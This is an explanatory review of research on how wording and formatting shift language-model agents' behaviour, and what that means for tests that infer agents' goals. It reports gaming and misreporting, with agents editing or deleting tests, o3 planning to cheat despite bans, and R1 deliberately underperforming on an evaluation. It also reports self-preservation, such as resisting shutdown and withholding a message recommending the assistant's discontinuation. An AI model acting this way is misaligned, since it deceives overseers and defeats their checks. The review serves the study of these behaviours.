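# How Wording and Formatting Change the Behaviour of Language-Model Agents, and What This Means for Tests of Their Goals

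## What does changing an agent's instructions reveal about its goals?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should come next. An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps, such as running a command, reading the output and then choosing its next action. Coding agents are a typical example. Those in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) could list, read and write files, run tests on the code they had written, and submit a final report.

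Two people who want the same thing from an agent will word their requests differently, and the agent may act differently as a result. In an instruction-variation test, researchers deliberately add a rule to an agent's instructions or alter one detail, then infer the agent's goals from how its behaviour changes. The weakness of these tests is that researchers cannot change what an instruction means without also changing its words, so the new wording may be what changed the behaviour.

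### Proxy goals

A proxy goal is a stand-in for the intended goal. The two are usually achieved together, but one can be achieved without the other. For a programmer who wants a program repaired, the obvious proxy is passing the tests. A repaired program passes its tests, but a broken program can also pass if someone deletes the tests it fails.

In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to play a video game by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. The system was rewarded for reaching a coin, which lay at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the system generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system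 learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it later. The definition requires the system to remain competent, because getting stuck on the first obstacle would show a lack of skill and be little evidence about its goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system and found a case in the language model Gopher. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a user wants the value of an expression with two unknowns and the model asks for each unknown before computing. When they then gave it 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although its instructions told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Its behaviour fitted the goal "ask at least one question, then compute". They define a goal as a task that the behaviour can be viewed as solving, whether or not the model represents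 or desires it. This definition is enough for most experiments on agents, because an operator mainly needs to know how the agent will act when the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions.

A coding agent could acquire the goal of passing tests in the same way. Suppose its developers trained it only on problems with sound tests that it could not touch. Working code was then the only thing that earned the reward, and "write working code" and "pass the tests" were indistinguishable. In a folder where the agent can edit the tests, they separate. (If the training itself rewarded doctored tests, the fault lies in the reward, and researchers speak of specification gaming. The finished agent may behave identically.)

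Why can't one simply watch the agent and see which goal it has? Langosco and colleagues write the inference as a probability calculation, which in simplified notation is

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

After we see an agent's behaviour, the plausibility of a goal is proportional to its plausibility beforehand times the probability of that behaviour if the agent pursued the goal. In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" make the same run equally probable, so a thousand more of those levels would not change their relative plausibility, but a level with the coin elsewhere would. Even then, some other goals still fit the behaviour. The researchers noted that "run towards a tall, left-facing wall" would also explain what they saw, and they needed further experiments to favour "go right" over it.

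*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes the stricter view that an observer who sees only behaviour cannot know what goal, if any, a system has learned. Behaviour alone cannot make us certain of a goal, but the coin experiments did make some candidate goals much less plausible than others, and tests on agents can realistically aim to do the same.

### Two ways to vary an instruction

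In the video game the researchers could move the coin. With a language-model agent the easiest thing to move is the text it receives.

A prohibition test adds an explicit ban on the suspect action. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed in which models can cheat at arithmetic puzzles by tampering with the file that checks their answers, has a mild and a strict ban. The mild ban is a request to leave that file alone and use legitimate arithmetic. The strict ban opens with "IMPORTANT", puts "MUST NOT" in capitals and includes a warning that any trick will invalidate the solution. The prompts in *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, which adapts several published cheating and shutdown scenarios, range from "Please win at all costs" to "Please don't cheat".

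The other design changes one stated fact or aim in the prompt, the text a model receives, and holds the rest fixed. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, call this a prompt counterfactual. In one of their scenarios, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, has to polish a company's funding email and finds in the company's files that its main client uses the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. The researchers changed the email's recipient and kept the surveillance material the same. Kimi disclosed the problem in 65% of runs when the recipients were new investors, 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter and 11% for landlords. They concluded that Kimi disclosed partly to protect people with money at stake, because the recipient should have mattered much less if Kimi had acted purely from an objection to surveillance.

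*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why a change in behaviour is more useful here than a raw rate. Suppose a model resists being shut down in some scenario. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario, which researchers built to bring out such behaviour, may be contrived enough to push a model into anything. The raw rate fits both explanations. If researchers remove the threat to the model and change nothing else, only the self-preservation explanation clearly predicts that the resistance will fall.

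Even when only one fact is changed, an agent's new behaviour can have several explanations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that learns through extra training that its grader prefers one coding style, and then starts to write in that style. The model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants the style as well. The training may also have made the style more salient, with no aim involved.

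### A ban that seems to work

An invented case with round numbers makes the difficulty easier to see. A developer gives a coding agent a program with a bug, a folder of tests, and the instruction "Make the tests pass." The developer runs this 100 times, since the model chooses its words partly at random and no two runs need go alike. In 40 runs the agent edits the tests, say by deleting the one that fails. The developer then adds "Do not edit the tests" and starts another 100 runs. Now the agent edits the tests in 14. (The behaviour itself is no invention: the agents that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied sometimes edited tests under a ban in capital letters.)

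One reading is that the agent's goal was always to pass the tests, but that it follows a rule against a shortcut when given one. The 40 runs would then show the agent pursuing a proxy goal, and the drop would show it obeying the rule. The developer would still have reason to worry about every other shortcut, because nobody can ban them all in advance.

The agent may instead have not understood that editing the tests was unwanted. "Make the tests pass" does not rule out changing them, and developers do sometimes want an outdated test corrected. If so, the agent was trying to do what the developer wanted and guessed wrong in 40 runs. It learned from the ban that the developer did not want the tests edited, and the remedy is to write better instructions.

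The remaining possibility is that the rate moved because the text changed, as it would have with any rewording, and not because of the agent's aims or understanding. If the developer had written "Please get the whole test suite passing", with no ban, the count might also have dropped to 14, or it might have gone up.

Gerson and Aditya offer a rule of thumb in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*: if clarifying the task's priorities eliminates a behaviour, the behaviour was probably an artefact of unclear instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* draws that inference about models that had resisted shutdown. A commenter under the post argued from the same data that the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would serve their task but gave explicit instructions more weight. Under either explanation, the models would obey the clarified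 instruction. Strengthening the ban in steps doesn't distinguish the explanations either, as a comment under *Why Did My Model Do That?* points out, because the rate of the behaviour should fall smoothly as the counter-instruction becomes more explicit, whether the model is confused or has a real aim of its own.

In the remaining 14 runs, the agent broke the ban. These runs look like the best evidence of a proxy goal, since the agent pursued passing tests despite an explicit rule. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports real behaviour of this kind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, told OpenAI's model o3 not to cheat on a programming task, and o3 still planned to cheat in a majority of runs. On another task, METR asked o3 whether its cheating plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times, which makes it hard to attribute the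 cheating to misunderstanding.

Other explanations for why a model breaks a ban are harder to dismiss. METR acknowledges that a model may treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. On a task that allowed only a small set of operations, METR could not tell whether models broke this rule as a learned strategy or because they had forgotten it.

An agent can also notice an instruction but give more weight to something else it has read. Aditya and Gerson studied a scenario in which DeepSeek's R1 deliberately did badly on a maths evaluation after reading a file which said that a score above 50% would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. They added a sentence explaining that the aim was to measure its maximum ability accurately. R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs (34.9%), and in its written reasoning it often acknowledged the new sentence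 but then gave priority to the file. More thorough changes meant to clarify what the user wanted reduced the rate to 6.3%. Anyone who had tried only the single sentence could easily have concluded that R1 had a persistent goal of its own.

### Wording, meaning and chance

The developer's ban changed both the meaning of the instruction and its surface form (its wording, order and layout). To separate these two changes, we need names for the different ways an instruction can change between batches of runs.

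| What the developer does | Effect on the meaning | Example, starting from "Make the tests pass." |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Keeps it, so the correct behaviour stays the same | "Get all the tests to pass." |
| Clarification | Adds or settles something the original left open | "Make the tests pass by repairing the program." |
| Format change | Keeps it, and keeps the words too | The same sentence as a bullet point under the heading "Task" |
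| Repeat run | None, since the text is identical | "Make the tests pass.", run another 100 times |

"Do not edit the tests" is a clarification. Ozer and Nti added another in an exploratory run, stating that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and cheating stopped in all 280 episodes. Format changes can be very slight. One of the changes Järviniemi and colleagues tested was only to the names of the tags in which a model was to put its reasoning.

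An agent's behaviour can vary even when exactly the same text runs again, and the amount by which it varies is the repeat-run floor. A difference between two instructions is not evidence that the wording matters unless it exceeds this floor. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran one robot-control system twice from the same 500 starting positions with the same instructions, and the two runs disagreed on whether the robot had succeeded in 4% of episodes. The system does not choose its actions at random; the variation came from small numerical differences in the computation. The developer's gap of 26 in 100 exceeds the floor, and would hardly ever occur if both instructions produced the same rate and the runs were independent.

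Paraphrases and clarifications are harder to tell apart than the table makes them look. Li and colleagues told a language model to reword robot instructions without changing any object, attribute, spatial relation or goal, and had a second model check that the result was equivalent. One of the researchers then read the 240 paraphrases they had used and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task.

In the coding example, too, an apparently harmless rewording changes the meaning. Unlike "Make the tests pass", "Fix the code so that the tests pass" names the code as the thing to fix, which hints that the tests should stay as they are. An agent that edited fewer tests after reading it would be responding sensibly to that hint. The strict ban in *Countdown-Code* combines the two kinds of change, since its capitals are surface form and its warning about an invalid solution is information about consequences.

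The developer's drop from 40 to 14 combines the effect of what the ban means with the effect of changing the text at all, in unknown proportions. Only the part of the drop that exceeds what paraphrases would have caused is a response to the ban, and only that part helps show whether the agent had a proxy goal or had misread the request. If paraphrases typically shift such a rate by two or three points, the developer can ignore them, but if they shift it by twenty, the developer has learned very little about the agent's goals.

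## How much does wording change how well models and agents do a task?

Researchers have measured wording effects most thoroughly on tasks with a right answer, where a paraphrase should make no difference. Averaged over hundreds of questions, rewording usually changes a model's accuracy by a few percentage points. On any single question, it can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and it can reduce the number of tasks that some multi-step agents complete by a third or more. The developer with the buggy program ran the agent 100 times on the same task, so results for single tasks matter more to that test than averages do.

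*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result in which Sclar and colleagues changed only trivial features of a prompt's formatting and saw accuracy vary by as much as 76 percentage points. This is a maximum from an earlier generation of models, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical rewording affects a typical model.

### Steady averages, unsteady questions

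Faghih and colleagues tested ordinary rewording on four benchmarks, or public sets of test questions. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematical problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers removed those that failed checks for equivalence. The 13 models tested ranged from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Every model always picked the most probable next fragment of text, so random choice could not produce differences between wordings, although numerical noise like that in Li and colleagues' robot can still produce some.

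Average accuracy changed little. The mean over all wordings was usually within five points of the accuracy on the original wording, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. For each question, the researchers also compared the model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all the wordings. They then counted the questions on which any two wordings gave different results. Five of their rows show the pattern. All figures are percentages, except the change in accuracy, which is in points.

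| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Change in accuracy if the most common result counts | Questions whose most common result differs from the original one | Questions on which any wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | +0.1 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0 | −0.4 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B, GSM8K | 94.2 | −1.9 | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
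| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | −0.5 | 21.8 | 47.2 |

Average accuracy can stay about the same while results on many individual questions change, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a rewording turns a share *g* of the questions from wrong to right and a share *l* from right to wrong. Accuracy changes by *g* − *l*, but the share of questions whose result changes is *g* + *l*. If *g* is 9% and *l* is 10%, accuracy falls by one point, but the result changes on 19% of the questions. In the fourth row, the most extreme case, accuracy does not change, but the result changes on almost a quarter of the questions.

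Faghih and colleagues describe these changes as switches between correct and incorrect answers, which overstates some of them. On the two factual benchmarks, they scored each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted a switch between the last two as a change. The small Qwen model in the last row was right on 1.1% of SimpleQA questions in the original wording and on 0.6% when scored by its most common result. So at most 1.7% of the questions can have moved into or out of "correct", and the other changes, on about 20% of the questions, must be switches between a wrong answer and no attempt. The mathematical benchmarks have no "not attempted" category, and the share of questions that changed on them ranged from under 3% for GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K to 23% for the smallest Qwen 3 on MATH-500.

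A small experiment in the same paper points to the same effect on willingness to answer. Seven models wrote their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, and six then got more questions right. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far less often. Much of what looked like recovered knowledge came from a greater willingness to guess.

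The researchers also scored models in two other ways. The first score counts a question as solved if the model gets it right in at least one wording, and the second only if it does so in every wording. On some benchmarks the first score was about 30 points higher than ordinary accuracy, which the researchers interpret as knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. Some of the difference will be luck, since a model that guesses has more chances to be right when it sees a question several times. The second score was always lower than ordinary accuracy.

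Averages are good enough for ranking models, as Faghih and colleagues say. But an instruction-variation test usually uses only one or a few scenarios, so the effects of wording are much less likely to cancel out.

### Agents that leave the book on the shelf

An agent has to keep acting on its reading of an instruction for dozens of steps, whereas a question-answering model only has to reply. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how rewording instructions affects agents in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household. The agent receives an instruction such as "put a book in sidetable", reads a description of what it can see, and chooses an action at each step, for up to 50 steps. It has to open a drawer to learn what is inside.

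ALFWorld builds its instructions from 12 fixed templates, which makes controlled rewording easy. The researchers reworded the request in nine ways, some close to the original ("set a book in the sidetable") and some indirect, such as asking whether the book is in the sidetable yet or remarking that the sidetable is missing a book. Separately, they reworded the object names in two ways, by adding a word ("hardcover book") or substituting a synonym ("novel", "end table"). Using each rewording alone and pairing every request rewording with every name rewording gives 29 types of paraphrase. Applying these to 226 instructions yields 6,554 paraphrases, which form a benchmark called ALFWorld-Para.

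Every model did worse on it, losing between 21% and 52% of its original success rate. The best agent, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld with a reinforcement-learning method called GiGPO, fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. The breakdown by type of paraphrase is more informative than the total. The first four agents in the table each learned the household tasks through a different reinforcement-learning method, and the last two are general models that received only a prompt.

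| Agent | Original instructions | Request reworded, names kept | Word added to names | Names replaced by synonyms | All paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 7B | 95.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 | 61.8 |
| StraTA, 7B | 92.1 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 62.5 |
| PPO, 7B | 86.0 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 | 49.8 |
| GRPO, 7B | 75.8 | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 82.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 | 60.1 |
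| Mistral Small 3, 24B | 80.7 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 | 63.8 |

Most of GiGPO's loss comes from synonyms, which appear in 10 of the 29 types. Over the other 19 types, its success rate averages about 88%, eight points below the original. The overall drop of 34 points would therefore have been much smaller if the benchmark had included fewer synonym types. Among the rewordings of the request, questions and hints lowered success the most.

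Rewording also removed most of the differences between agents. GiGPO leads Qwen3-14B by 13.7 points on the original instructions and by 1.7 on the paraphrases. PPO leads GRPO by 10.2 points before rewording and trails it by 1.1 afterwards. Kim and colleagues call this a reversal of the rankings, but a gap of one point is closer to a tie. It is safer to conclude that the ranking on one fixed set of templates did little to predict the ranking under other wordings.

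Narrow training does not seem to have made the agents lose the ability to match synonyms such as "novel" and "book", which was the researchers' first guess. The researchers gave each model a synonym and the full list of ALFWorld's object labels, and asked for the matching label. The 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly in nearly 80% of cases, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. Reinforcement learning had hardly changed their accuracy.

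The agents also found the objects. When a target was in view, the trained agents took it in more than 90% of cases with the original names, but in only 20% to 56% with synonyms. An agent looking for a "novel" would open the right drawer, read that it held a "book", and move on. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view, since it can't tell whether something labelled "novel" is in a drawer it hasn't opened.

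To test whether the synonyms caused the failures, the researchers wrote a small program, BINDIntent, that tracks which objects an agent has seen and, once it finds a good enough match, replaces the synonym in the instruction with the environment's own label. With the agent unchanged, GiGPO's success on synonym instructions rose from 12.1% to 57.6%, so the wording alone caused a large part of its failures.

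Three annotators from the research group compared 328 of these paraphrases with their originals. After reviewing the split votes, the researchers counted 97.3% as having the same meaning, whereas a third of the robot paraphrases of Li and colleagues changed the task. The failures in this benchmark were all in the choice of words, and the researchers deliberately kept them, including "love apple" for a tomato and "cackleberry" for an egg. These few oddities can't explain a fall from 87% to 12%, but they show that some of the synonyms are harder to understand than the words most users would choose.

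The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, where rewording lowered the scores of four trained agents by 10% to 20%. Rewording the request barely changed the average score (between 50.4 and 52.2, compared with 50.9 originally), while using synonyms lowered it to 29.9.

These agents show how behaviour can mislead an observer who is trying to infer goals. An agent that searches a house competently but walks past the book looks as if it wants something else. In a sense it does, since its behaviour fits "take the object whose label appears in the instruction" better than "take the object the user means", and its training instructions never separated the two. But the same agent can pick out the right object when shown the full list of labels. It succeeds 96% of the time with the original instructions and almost never with synonyms, so an observer who tested only one wording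 would have missed the difference.

### The prompt-robustness ratio

The agents in Kim and colleagues' study are small by current standards. For large commercial models, the broadest measurement is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two agent benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

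GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, instructions to the simulated customer also keep its later messages in the new style. The researchers summarise the effect in a prompt-robustness ratio:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

Acc_0 is the agent's accuracy on the original prompts, and Acc_para is its accuracy on the paraphrases. The score is the ratio Acc_para/Acc_0, so an agent that falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. The "min" caps the ratio at 1, so an agent that improves on the paraphrases scores the same as one that doesn't change.

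Rabanser and colleagues also measured how agents cope with failing tools and with changes in data format. Most models scored close to 1 on both, but the prompt-robustness ratio varied much more from model to model. On τ-bench, most of the strongest models did almost as well with paraphrased prompts, but on GAIA several did markedly worse. The researchers suggest that this difference depends on how much freedom the task leaves. A customer-service agent has a short list of valid actions, and a slightly different reading of the request still leads to one of them. An agent with access to the whole web may start a different search and never return to the right one. If they are right, a coding agent with a command line and a folder of files is probably more like an agent on GAIA.

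The paper shows the ratios for individual models only in charts, but a leaderboard run by the same university allows an estimate for one agent. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives its top-ranked agent an accuracy of 68.5% and an overall robustness of 0.91, with 0.99 for tool failures and 0.98 for changes of format. If the overall figure is the plain average of three ratios, as it is in the paper, the prompt-robustness ratio must be about 0.76. The agent's accuracy on the paraphrases would then be about 52%. This drop is hard to see in the overall figure because the other two ratios are close to 1.

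The ratio misses some of the variance that wording causes. Because it divides one average by another, gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel out, as described above. An agent that solves 50 of 100 tasks in the original wording and only the other 50 in the paraphrases has a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio is also capped, so it shows when rewording lowers a rate but not when it raises one. A tester who studies misbehaviour needs to know about both.

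Some of the paraphrases may well raise accuracy. One sample task in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its paraphrases mentions France and then asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. In the terms used here, that paraphrase is a clarification. If such easier versions offset paraphrases that confuse the agent, the ratio is near 1 and the agent appears unaffected by wording.

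The cap also biases the ratio downward when accuracies differ by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on each of 26 tasks, however they are worded. If it attempts each task five times with the original prompt and five times with paraphrases, the two accuracies will usually differ a little by luck. The paraphrases will come out ahead about half the time, and the cap will then lower the ratio to 1, but it leaves ratios below 1 unchanged. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the agent's average ratio would be about 0.96. A reported ratio of 0.96 on so few tasks is therefore compatible with no wording effect.

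Rabanser and colleagues measured this luck in real agents by running each task five times on identical text, with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it. They computed an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They describe the results as low across all models. The top agent on the GAIA leaderboard scores 0.84, which is what an agent would get if a quarter of its tasks had one run that differed from the other four and the rest gave the same result every time. Results vary enough between identical runs that a single failure on a reworded task is very little evidence that the rewording caused it.

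### Does layout matter as much as wording?

The 76-point swing came from formatting alone, but more recent evidence suggests that formatting changes, such as moving an instruction into a bullet point, disturb agents less than rephrasing does. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared the two kinds of change directly. Zhang and Guo ran ten models on the mathematical benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Each model worked in two modes, reasoning step by step in one and alternating reasoning with actions in the other. With eight extra configurations that used other models to write the paraphrases, this makes 68 combinations, or cells.

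Each of the 1,530 original questions had up to five variants. Two changed the wording, one by paraphrasing the whole question and the other by replacing two or three common verbs or adjectives with synonyms. The other three kept the original words but changed their presentation: one reordered the sentences while keeping the final question in place, one turned statements into a list, and one inserted an irrelevant sentence. The researchers recorded whether the agent's final answer to each variant differed from its answer to the original, regardless of whether either answer was correct. Wording changes altered the answer more often than presentation changes did, by 19.69 percentage points on average, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells.

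Wording changes also alter more characters than formatting changes do, so the size of the change could explain the gap. To test this, Zhang and Guo compared variants that differed from the original by similar amounts. The gap was 18.90 points before matching and 19.69 after they matched variants by the number of edited characters. Matching by three other measures of size gave gaps between 19 and 21 points.

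The direction of the result is believable, but there is good reason to doubt its size. When Zhang and Guo left out the Qwen models, the average gap over the remaining 48 cells was 11.10 points. The average over all 68 cells was 19.69, so the 20 Qwen cells must average about 40. Zhang and Guo then tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had kept out of the analysis. Its gap was about one point in the four cells where they had predicted a clear effect, and 0.4 points in the other two. A gap of 40 points in small Qwen models and one point in a larger one looks more like a property of particular models, or of the method, than a general fact about agents.

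The study's method may explain the gap between paraphrases and presentation changes. A Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters wrote most of the paraphrases, and another Qwen model checked whether they still asked the same question. A weak writer will sometimes change the question, which makes a different answer appropriate. The presentation variants came from fixed rules, which are very unlikely to change the question. Zhang and Guo replaced the writer with a model from a different family in eight configurations, and the gap sizes under the two writers were only weakly correlated (0.34, which eight configurations can't distinguish from zero). When a second judge, also from a different family, reviewed 1,486 of the original judge's decisions, the two agreed only moderately. By the second judge's verdicts, the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 configurations.

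Zhang and Guo do not report how often answers change when the same prompt is run again, which weakens any claim about how often rewording changes an answer. This matters less for the comparison between wording and layout, because run-to-run noise should affect both about equally and largely cancel out.

Rabanser and colleagues independently tested much stronger models. When they changed the format, for example by using lower-case text, writing dates in another style, renaming database fields or reordering bullet points, most models lost little or no accuracy. The same models varied widely when the instructions were in a different user's words. Two quite different studies have therefore found that recent agents are more sensitive to wording than to layout, though the 20-point figure should not be taken as the size of the difference.

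There is less evidence on the effect of order alone. Zhang and Guo average the effect of reordering with the effects of list formatting and irrelevant sentences, and Rabanser and colleagues combine it with a larger set of changes, so neither result isolates it. Both also concern harmless reordering. Zhang and Guo's rule reorders the facts but leaves the question at the end. Moving a prohibition from the first line of a long prompt to the middle is a more drastic change, and testers should not assume it is equally safe.

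They also looked at where in a run the difference arises, using 1,800 runs of the 14-billion-parameter model. The agent's first action was usually the same after either kind of change. From the second step on, the written reasoning drifted further from the original after a wording change than after a layout change, and the disturbance lasted about 0.17 steps longer. They call this stealth divergence. The lasting effect is small, and in their main set of models it appeared clearly on GSM8K but not on MATH or HotpotQA. Part of the drift may be trivial, since an agent that reads "purchase" where the original had "buy" will tend to write "purchase" in its reasoning. Still, someone who monitors an agent by checking only its first action after a rewording can easily miss a change that appears later.

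### Larger and newer models

Faghih and colleagues compared six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the larger models were more accurate and their results changed less when the wording changed. On GSM8K, the share of questions whose most common result across rewordings differed from the result with the original wording fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to about 4% for the largest. Letting the models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering also improved both accuracy and consistency, but the results for many questions still changed.

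Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because a model that is right on 94% of the questions has few wrong answers that a rewording could correct, and if it finds most of the questions easy, a rewording rarely makes it wrong. Size helps less consistently on harder questions. On SimpleQA, rewording changed the result for 13.9% of questions with GPT-4.1 but only 6.9% with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which was right less than half as often. The steadiest model on that benchmark was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, at 1.8%. It declined to answer about 97% of the questions, so there was little for rewording to change. Rewording will likewise change little when an agent nearly always or almost never shows a particular misbehaviour.

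Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that scale reduces the damage in ALFWorld but, as they conclude, does not prevent it. Even their largest model lost a fifth of its successes. Among the general models, those with 14 to 24 billion parameters lost 21% to 27% of their successes, against 43% to 46% for those with 7 to 8 billion. As Kim and colleagues point out, the smaller models also failed many of the original tasks, so some of their loss may be general unreliability. Training on the task did not give the same protection. The GiGPO agent beat Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model by 15 points on the original instructions but did much worse than that model on synonyms.

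Rabanser and colleagues report that the newest models in their set, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026, generally showed modest improvements in prompt robustness, although accuracy rose steadily over two years. Larger models in their set were on average more robust to changed prompts and conditions, but often less consistent from one run to the next, perhaps because they have more ways of solving a task. With a large model, a tester may therefore need more repeat runs of the same text to distinguish the effect of a wording change from ordinary variation between runs.

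## How much does wording change how often a model misbehaves?

Researchers infer an agent's goal from how often it misbehaves in an instruction-variation test, so a rewording that changes this rate undermines the test. Researchers have studied the effect of wording on misbehaviour less than its effect on accuracy, but the results so far look similar. Averaged over hundreds of requests or scenarios, paraphrasing usually changes the rate of misbehaviour by a few percentage points. On a single request, or under a single short instruction, it can determine whether the model misbehaves at all.

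### Odds and log-odds

Misbehaviour is often rare, and changes in rare behaviour look deceptively small in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but misbehaviour becomes five times as common in one case and hardly more common in the other. Researchers therefore often compare odds. If the probability of an act is p, its odds are

odds = p / (1 − p)

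The developer's agent edited the tests in 40 of 100 runs, so the odds of an edit were 40/60, or 0.67. After the ban, it edited them in 14 of 100 runs, so the odds were 14/86, or 0.16. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.1, so the ban cut the odds to roughly a quarter.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds, which makes effects easy to combine and compare. Doubling the odds, for example, adds 0.69 whatever the starting rate. Järviniemi and colleagues give four examples of roughly doubling the odds: 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98%. The developer's ban lowered the log-odds by 1.41, from −0.41 to −1.82.

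A rate of exactly zero cannot be shown on the scale, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers therefore have nothing to compare when a model never misbehaves in a scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5 misbehaved in only one of the 11 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built, so no rewording could have lowered its rate in the other ten.

### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

Those scenarios are all set in workplaces, and in each one a model can do something that the people it works for would disapprove of, which the researchers call unsanctioned behaviour. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can hold back a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can classify a serious security alert about an AI system as spam. The researchers wrote a description of the unsanctioned act for each scenario,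 and another language model checked every run against it.

They then varied 12 factors in the scenarios, such as whether the model faces replacement and what date the scenario gives. For every run they drew a setting for each factor at random, independently of the others. Two runs might differ in ten ways at once, but over many runs the differences in all the other factors average out, and a logistic regression can estimate the effect of each factor separately:

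log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for one model in one scenario, F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, and each c is the amount a setting adds to the log-odds. An effect of 0.69 doubles the odds of misbehaviour whether the model misbehaves often or rarely.

The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. About 21% of the runs contained unsanctioned behaviour. This is not an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers had adjusted the scenarios until misbehaviour appeared.

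They call six of the factors strategic, because an agent that weighs the consequences of its actions should respond to them. The strategic factors are whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want, whether the model is under threat, whether someone will review its actions, whether the unsanctioned act would work, and whether anyone can read its reasoning. They call the other six non-strategic.

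To compare the two groups, the researchers fitted the regression with the strategic factors only, with the non-strategic factors only, with all 12, and with none. Let A′, B′ and C′ be the improvements in fit that the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors and all 12 bring over the version with none. The share belonging to the strategic factors is then

share = (A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

This averages the improvement from the strategic factors alone (A′) and the improvement from adding them when the other six are already present (C′ − B′), then divides by the total improvement (C′). For example, if A′ = 60, B′ = 50 and C′ = 100, the share is 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is high or low.

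Most of the non-strategic factors change what the model's instructions or surroundings mean, so they don't show that wording matters as much as threats and goals do.

| Non-strategic factor | What varied | Change in meaning | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about misalignment | From encouragement to ignore usual norms to a detailed ban on deception, sabotage and similar acts | Large | Among the four largest |
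| Instruction about independence | From acting without human help to deferring to humans in difficult situations | Large | Among the four largest |
| Instruction about reasoning | Whether and how to think before acting | Moderate | Smaller |
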